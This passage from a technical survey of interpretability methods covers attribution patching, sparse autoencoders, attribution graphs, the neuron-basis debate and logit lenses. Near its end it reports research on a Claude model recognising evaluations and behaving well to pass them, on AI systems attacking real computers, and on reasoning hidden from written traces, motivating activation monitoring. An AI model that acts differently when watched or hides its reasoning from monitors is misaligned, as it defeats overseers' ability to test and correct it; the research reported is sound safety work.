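Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input, with internal activations in place of pixels and the changed run as the baseline. A forward pass on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. These three passes replace the 2.7 billion in the Chinchilla example. Mørch and colleagues used a Taylor expansion to save computation in the same way in 1995.

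Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter, then patching the highest-ranked components exactly. This exposes components whose effects the gradient overestimated, but still misses important components ranked near the bottom, so they concentrated on those misses.

A simple example shows how the estimates go wrong. Suppose the output is $\min(a, 1)$, and $a$ is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the changed run. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true fall is 1. The activation falls by 2, and the estimated fall is 2 times the gradient:

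| Where the gradient is measured | Gradient | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, $a = 2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Changed run, $a = 0$ | 1 | 2 |
| Average along the path from 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The output is saturated at the clean run, so the component seems unimportant there. The slope is steep at the changed run but applies to only half of the distance. Averaging the slopes gives the exact effect because the average includes both parts of the path.

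### Better estimates

Most attempts to improve attribution patching either compute part of the effect exactly or replace the gradient with something that describes a larger change.

AtP*, introduced by Kramár and colleagues, exactly computes the softmax in attention, the step where they found saturation most troublesome. When it patches a query or a key, it recalculates the attention weights and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. If the saturating step in the example were the softmax, AtP* would compute its fall from 1 to 0 exactly and get the right answer. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

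AtP* also reduces errors caused by cancellation. A component may affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. But if the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −10, the estimated total is 0 and the component falls to the bottom of the ranking. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Effects that cancel in one pass are unlikely to cancel in all of them. On Pythia-12B, an open model, most of the improvement for attention components came from the softmax correction.

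Other researchers score the connections between components, called edges, instead of the components themselves. Edge attribution patching estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. The 2023 paper *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compared these estimates with exact patching and found that they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. For one badly overestimated edge, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the full change.

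A version called EAP-IG adds Integrated Gradients by blending the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and averaging the gradients at those points. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this helps when the output is flat at the clean prompt and a single gradient there would miss an important edge. The estimate depends on the number of points. With the formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using one point would mean taking the gradient only at the changed prompt, which would give 2 in the example. Using five evenly spaced points would give 1.2, provided that $a$ changes in proportion to the blend.

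Blending the prompts also changes every activation at once, whereas an exact patch changes only one. Another version blends the activations directly. If it blended only one component's activation, the average gradient would give that component's exact patching effect, but doing this separately for every component would take more computation than ordinary patching. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

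*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from an older method, relevance propagation. For an activation function, the coefficient is based on the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. In the example, the ratio at the clean run is 1/2, so the estimated fall is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which is correct. But if $a$ were 1 in the changed run, the estimate would be 0.5 even though the output would not fall. The ratio works best when the changed activation is close to zero.

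Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods take two forward passes and one backward pass. RelP improved the correlation less for attention outputs. Unlike a plain gradient, RelP needs rules suited to each model's architecture.

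### Where the errors come from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that corrections aimed at the patched component miss the main source of error, which is the rest of the network's response to the patch. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to $a$, the corrected estimate is

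$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\cdot\delta + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

The extra term measures how the slope changes in the direction of the patch, including the effects of all later layers. It was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, which is measured at the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with only the local curvature produced errors above 750%, larger than the errors without correction.

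The original estimate is probably reliable if the extra term is small relative to it. If the two are about the same size, even the estimate's sign could be wrong. Zhang and Wang use this comparison to flag which components to correct, and they split large patches into several steps. With five steps on Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error by up to 82%. A one-step correction would not help with $\min(a, 1)$, because its second derivative is zero at $a = 2$. The method relies on the smoother functions that most current language models use.

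*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error in GPT-2, so finding and correcting systematic errors is a good use of a limited number of exact patches. Accuracy also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.089 with exact patching, and for changes to direction words it predicted a large positive effect where the real effect was negative. Anyone using attribution patching on a new model should therefore check a sample of the estimates with exact patching.

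### How the methods rank

Researchers often use these scores to choose a circuit, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to test the resulting circuits. It covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

For each method, the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges and gives all others their activations from a changed prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

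$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark calculates $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. The performance ratio is the area under the curve, so higher is better.

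The table gives averages over the five task sets for Llama 3.1. The distances come from the original benchmark and from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which added RelP. The ratios are averages of the scores in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark.

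| Method | Distance | Performance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.74 | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| RelP on edges | 0.08 | – |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average across all the models by both measures. For Llama 3.1, it did better only on the performance ratio. RelP was level with plain edge attribution patching on distance, so its much closer match to exact patching in GPT-2 Large did not lead to a clearly better circuit here. Methods that score whole components did badly, partly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges.

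Exact patching of edges did not always score best either. On the indirect-object task, its distance was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the Qwen-2.5 result may be partly because exact patching is so slow that they had to use fewer examples. More fundamentally, they note that patching edges one at a time does not show what happens when thousands are replaced together, as in the benchmark. A method can therefore estimate single patches perfectly and still choose a poor circuit.

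In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one team combined the scores of several methods and achieved a performance ratio of 2.43 for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data. This brought the circuits closer to the full model in several cases, but for Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions, the circuit was farther from the full model than EAP-IG's, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

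By September 2026, a method that learns its scores had a large lead, with an average performance ratio of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train one score per component or edge by gradient descent. At every step, they choose at random how many components or edges to keep, blend the others towards their activations on the changed prompt, and adjust the scores to preserve the original answer. The method is still closely related to the older ones, because its scores after a single training step are, on average, a form of Integrated Gradients.

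A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a ratio of 1. A circuit can have a higher ratio if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the heads in GPT-2 that lower the logit of the name they attend to. A ratio of 5.6 therefore does not mean that the circuits describe the model 5.6 times better. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the ratio gives most weight to large circuits. They propose another measure that rewards small circuits for preferring the right answer. On that measure, their standard method beats Integrated Gradients or comes close behind it, depending on which parts are scored.

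### The choice of changed prompt

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. If the changed prompt replaced "Dallas" with "Houston", the answer would still be "Austin", and patching a component that carried only "Texas" would have no effect. With "Oakland", patching the same component could have a large effect, but patching one that responds only to the word "capital" would still have none, because both prompts contain that word. Mueller and colleagues say that the changed prompt largely defines the task. In the indirect-object sentences, for example, swapping in a random name tests whether the model can tell the right name from a random one.

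The prompts also have to line up token by token, which is easy for templates but difficult for ordinary text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list free-form answers and cases where no changed prompt is known as problems for future work.

Some researchers avoid a second prompt by setting activations to zero or to an average. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on an activation's usual value. An average preserves that value, but it also preserves any information shared by all the examples. For instance, if a head always signals that the next word is a name, replacing its output with an average over sentences about names will not remove that signal.

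### Unnatural mixtures and backup parts

Activation patching has an advantage over zeros and noise because the model produces the substituted value on some prompt. But the resulting combination of activations may be one that the model never produces. After a patch from the Oakland prompt, some activations may carry information about California while others still carry information about Texas. The output then depends partly on how the model processes the contradiction. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to removing words, and it still applies when each activation has a natural value.

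Patching can also miss components that have backups. The name-mover heads in GPT-2 small contribute strongly to the answer, yet disabling all of them barely changes it because other heads compensate. A small patching effect therefore shows that the model can manage without a component, but the model may still use it. Measuring a component's direct effect on the logits avoids the compensation by later layers but leaves out all indirect effects. Patching groups of components can reveal backups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and Wang and colleagues found the backups only after disabling a whole class of heads.

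### The dispute over patching directions

Researchers sometimes patch one direction in activation space instead of a whole component, to isolate a single piece of information. They can find the direction by training it so that swapping it has the expected effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that training the direction this way can produce one that controls the output even though the model does not normally use it.

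For example, let $x$ be 1 in the clean run and −1 in the changed run. A component holds two numbers, $(d, m)$, where $d$ equals $x$ but is not used by any later layer. Later layers use $m$, which is 0 in every normal run. The output is $x + m$, and $x$ reaches the output without passing through the component. Patching the whole component changes $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$ and leaves the output at 1, which correctly shows that the component does not contribute to the output.

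Now patch only the diagonal direction, $(1, 1)$. The clean activation has a part $(0.5, 0.5)$ along this direction, and the changed activation has $(-0.5, -0.5)$. Swapping one for the other gives

$$(1, 0) - (0.5, 0.5) + (-0.5, -0.5) = (0, -1).$$

The output falls from 1 to 0. The patch uses the difference in $d$ to switch on $m$, creating a connection that normal runs never use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because sensible explanations can also meet it, and that the illusions reported in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the directions. If Wu and colleagues are right, a direction can't be dismissed just because it has an unread part and a normally inactive part. But the example above would still mislead anyone who patched only the diagonal, and patching the whole component is an easy way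 to detect the error.

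## Learned features: sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A heat map over a sentence is easy to read because people already know what the words mean. Patching instead scores a model's internal components, whose activations are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. To explain a model's internal steps, researchers needed units whose meanings people can name.

Some neurons in early networks matched recognisable concepts, but others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that polysemanticity makes the neuron a poor unit for understanding a network, and trained a second network to find better units.

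### Directions in place of neurons

The search for better units starts from two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation vector is then a sum of the directions $d_i$ of the features that are present, each multiplied by its strength $c_i$:

$$a \approx \sum_i c_i d_i.$$

The stream vector at "Dallas", for example, might be a "city" direction plus a "Texas" direction plus some others.

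According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Directions that are not quite at right angles overlap slightly, which does little harm if few features are present at once, and most features are absent from most texts.

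Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent three features. It could use three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so a later layer can recover the features correctly. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The later layer then detects the right features but at half their strength.

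Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways polysemantic neurons can arise. For instance, two features could lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal, so the features don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

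A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for every feature in a large set:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

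The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features. The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the network could avoid the second penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

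The three directions above can serve as a tiny autoencoder if the encoder and decoder both use them and all constants are zero. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU changes these to 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns (2, 0). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.2. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also give (2, 0), because the three directions add up to zero, but the loss would be 0.5. The penalty therefore favours the description with fewer features. It also makes strengths slightly too small, since the loss for this activation is lowest at a strength of 1.95. Some later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths instead of using a penalty.

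Training doesn't name the directions it produces, so researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest and the output tokens it promotes, or have a language model do so. These names can be misleading. A May 2026 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. For example, on the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed related to blue. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer when the researchers reversed or weakened it.

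The reconstruction is also imperfect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model's predictions become when its residual stream at one layer is replaced with the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The autoencoder may therefore leave out information the model needs.

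### From features to a graph

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model, but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs to show these connections. Each node is a feature at one token position, an input token or a possible output token. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on another. (CAGE, the method for tracing influence through an answer, also produces an attribution graph, but its nodes are pieces of text.)

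The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. Each feature reads the residual stream as it enters one MLP layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and later MLP layers. The researchers then substitute these features for the MLP layers to build a replacement model.

They then adjust the replacement model to match the original on one prompt. They record the original model's attention weights and normalisation scaling factors on that prompt and hold them fixed. They also add error terms equal to the difference between the true MLP outputs and the predicted ones.

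With these parts fixed, all the steps between one feature's output and another feature's input are linear. Let $a_s$ be the strength of a source feature and $z_t$ the total input to a target feature, before the target's own nonlinear function. The edge from the source to the target is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a_s}.$$

Each edge weight in an attribution graph is gradient times input, applied to features. One backward pass from a target gives the edges from all its sources. The pass stops at other features, so each edge measures only a direct effect.

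Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 with respect to the input of a "Texas" feature. The edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a "state" feature adds 0.3 and an error term adds 0.2, the "Texas" feature has a total input of 2. The gradient is exact here, unlike in attribution patching, because the replacement model is linear between features. The approximation comes from using the replacement model in place of the original. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show information moving from "Dallas" to "is" but not why a head attended to "Dallas".

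### The graph for the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues drew such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital city. Both paths then raise the probability of "Austin". A direct edge also connects "Dallas" to features that promote "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

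To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated the "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the graph alone because the answer came from the original model rather than the replacement model. The experiment shows that the model can use the state to choose the capital, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the shortcut.

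Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples came from that quarter.

### Could a random network give the same features?

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard statistical methods of the time, they found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns of similar false discoveries in neural networks. In one of its examples, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on networks with random weights and found plausible-looking features. Saliency maps that stay much the same when a network's weights are randomised are suspect for the same reason.

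One possible reason is that a random network still carries information about its input. An autoencoder could find a "Dallas" feature in such a network because the word always produces a similar activation. The feature would be readable without reflecting anything the network had learned. It is much harder to see how a random network could connect Dallas to Texas, or how changing that connection could produce "Sacramento". The objection is therefore strongest against judging a whole set of features by its average readability, and weaker against features that researchers have tested by intervention.

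An autoencoder can also reproduce activations fairly well using mostly the wrong directions, so good reconstruction is not enough evidence that it has found the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. No one can run the same check on a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features, and the failure rate might differ for real activations.

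### Practical tests and baselines

If the features are useful, it might not matter whether they are the true ones. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested their usefulness by comparing autoencoders with simpler methods on two tasks: detecting whether a concept was present in a text, and steering, which means changing a model's activations to bring a concept into its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Autoencoders were not competitive on either task, and gradient attribution methods did even worse at detection, the task they were used for. The best detectors learned from labelled examples of each concept, whereas autoencoders learn without labels. The results therefore apply mainly to cases where someone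 already knows what to look for and has examples of it.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested autoencoders on detecting harmful requests, a practical task where they expected autoencoders to have an advantage. Some requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. They thought a probe that used only a few autoencoder features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns, and so would work better on new kinds of data. They trained their probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other data sets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

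The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new data. A probe using a single autoencoder feature was much worse and could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on data like the training set but clearly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that this was not a fair test of autoencoders. Even a perfect set of features might not make a better classifier, because relying on only a few concepts may not help a classifier deal with new data. Marks thought a better test would have people choose which features a classifier may use. For example, a person could remove gender-related features from a classifier that predicts occupations, without needing examples that separate gender from occupation.

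The objection applies to the probes that used a few features, but it doesn't apply to another of the DeepMind results. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. These probes were also significantly worse on the new data, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

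The two sides agree more about discovery. Smith and colleagues used autoencoder features to find flaws in their own data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts, but thought they could have found these flaws in other ways with more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) similarly reports that simpler methods achieved similar results for several uses of autoencoders, including finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data. It also reports that adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary ones did not consistently improve accuracy.

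Anthropic still uses autoencoders to investigate transcripts of worrying behaviour. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson note that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many of the features concern syntax or particular words. To address this, they average the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

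As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it was correct 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary features, which often refer to specific words.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to learned features because neurons seemed unreadable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a "car" feature in an image classifier seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

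Cammarata also retrained the image classifier that contained the cat-and-car neuron, using modern improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained version. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis would instead predict more neurons with unrelated meanings, since a smaller network has less room to give each concept its own neuron.

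For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Part of the difference comes from a broader view of which meanings belong together. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as growth from one concept to related ones, but a stricter judge might count several meanings. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

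*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tests neurons in ways that depend less on judgement. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error (loss) by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The first test is easy because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron's subject. The second result is more impressive, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

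Earlier in the year, Arora and colleagues' work on neuron circuits had shown that part of the apparent advantage of autoencoters came from unequal comparisons. Previous researchers had compared autoencoder features with the outputs of MLP layers, where the final weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons before this mixing, which made circuits for matching verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. The gradient method also affected which units looked best. With Integrated Gradients, the neuron circuits still needed to be somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits, but RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly.

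They also repeated the Dallas study with neurons. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group never changed the top answer, so a sensible description did not guarantee a visible effect. In most of their 50 questions about capitals, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

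*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic Fellows Program) looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the token "John" for both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measure is more lenient than asking whether a neuron always has the same meaning, because a neuron could pass by adding one concept in one text and a different concept in another.

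In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. To detect harmful text, they chose neurons by description and effect. These neurons mostly beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. For steering, neurons needed no training and performed about as well as methods that do.

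### Replies to the case for neurons

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from only one model. The reply measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A low percentage can therefore still leave a great deal to explain. On the other hand, this count covers everything the model does to predict a token, whereas a researcher may need only a few hundred neurons to explain one choice between two verbs.

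Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Their router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so each neuron processes only a limited range of text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective on these groups. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

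In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used. Explanations would be most valuable in unfamiliar situations, such as jailbreaks, nonsense text or patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary documents might behave differently there.

Older networks also provide evidence against explaining models through their neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, explained the image classifier AlexNet better than its neurons did. This result could be consistent with Cammarata's argument that old architectures cause much of the mess.

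Even if most MLP neurons are readable, superposition could still occur elsewhere. The residual stream has no built-in units like neurons, because attention heads and MLP layers can write to it in any direction. Interpreting the stream therefore requires a way to find meaningful directions, such as training an autoencoder or using the vectors that neurons add.

### From complete decomposition to practical uses

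While this dispute continued, two leading laboratories moved away from the goal of breaking a model down completely into understandable parts, which had made the choice of units so important. Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that Google DeepMind's team would give autoencoder research a lower priority. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) extended the change to the whole effort to reverse-engineer models. It gave several reasons for disappointment: autoencoders still made significant errors, backup components made interventions hard to interpret, and most methods struggled with long reasoning and AI agents. The team now wanted to judge methods by their performance on specific safety tasks, though it did not rule out complete reverse-engineering.

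Its main example came from Anthropic, where researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model often recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When the researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoder features, which had taken far more work to develop, did no better.

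Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the past year the team had shifted from trying to fully understand models to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of that work involves investigating the causes of real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more of what it computes, so the team is working on ways to monitor activations directly.

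## Lenses: reading activations as vocabulary words

To monitor activations directly, people need a way to read them. They can train an autoencoder and then label its features, but a lens is quicker because it uses the model's existing unembedding matrix. In *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to the many variants, mischief (2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into roughly human-interpretable output, usually a probability for each token.

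### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It treats an activation from an earlier layer as if it came from the last one. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at one position and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, then

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation step. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher could apply this at the word "is" after every layer and look for the point where "Texas" or "Austin" enters the top ten.

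The logit lens assumes that all layers share one coordinate system, so a concept in a middle layer already has the same direction it will have at the output. This is plausible because every layer adds to the same stream, but Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix. Suppose the stream has just two numbers and the unembedding matrix's vector for "Texas" is (1, 0). If a middle layer stores "Texas" as (0, 1), the dot product is zero and the logit lens doesn't detect it, even if a later layer converts it to (1, 0).

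Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that this happens in practice. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues' summary of the work, activations differ more when more layers separate them, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects the mismatch by learning a matrix and a constant for each layer, trained to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones. But this training rewards the lens for predicting the answer from anything that correlates with it. On the Dallas prompt, a tuned lens could learn to show "Austin" as soon as an activation indicates Texas, which would hide the step a researcher wants to see.

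A more recent result partly supports the shared-coordinates assumption. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. However, most layers could share coordinates with each other but not with the model's final output, in which case the logit lens would fail in all of them.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens measures how later layers transform an activation instead of assuming that they leave it alone. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they compute

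$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\ t,\ s \ge t}\ \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},$$

where $L$ is the last layer.

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of gradients. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the last layer's stream at position $s$ changes with one number in the layer-$\ell$ stream at position $t$. The mean covers the starting positions $t$, every position $s$ from $t$ onward, and 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. It includes later positions because a concept may affect a word that the model writes several tokens later.

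The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with this matrix:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Sorting the probabilities gives a list of the words that the activation, on average, disposes the model to say now or later. In the two-number example, suppose the later layers swap the two numbers. Then

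$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

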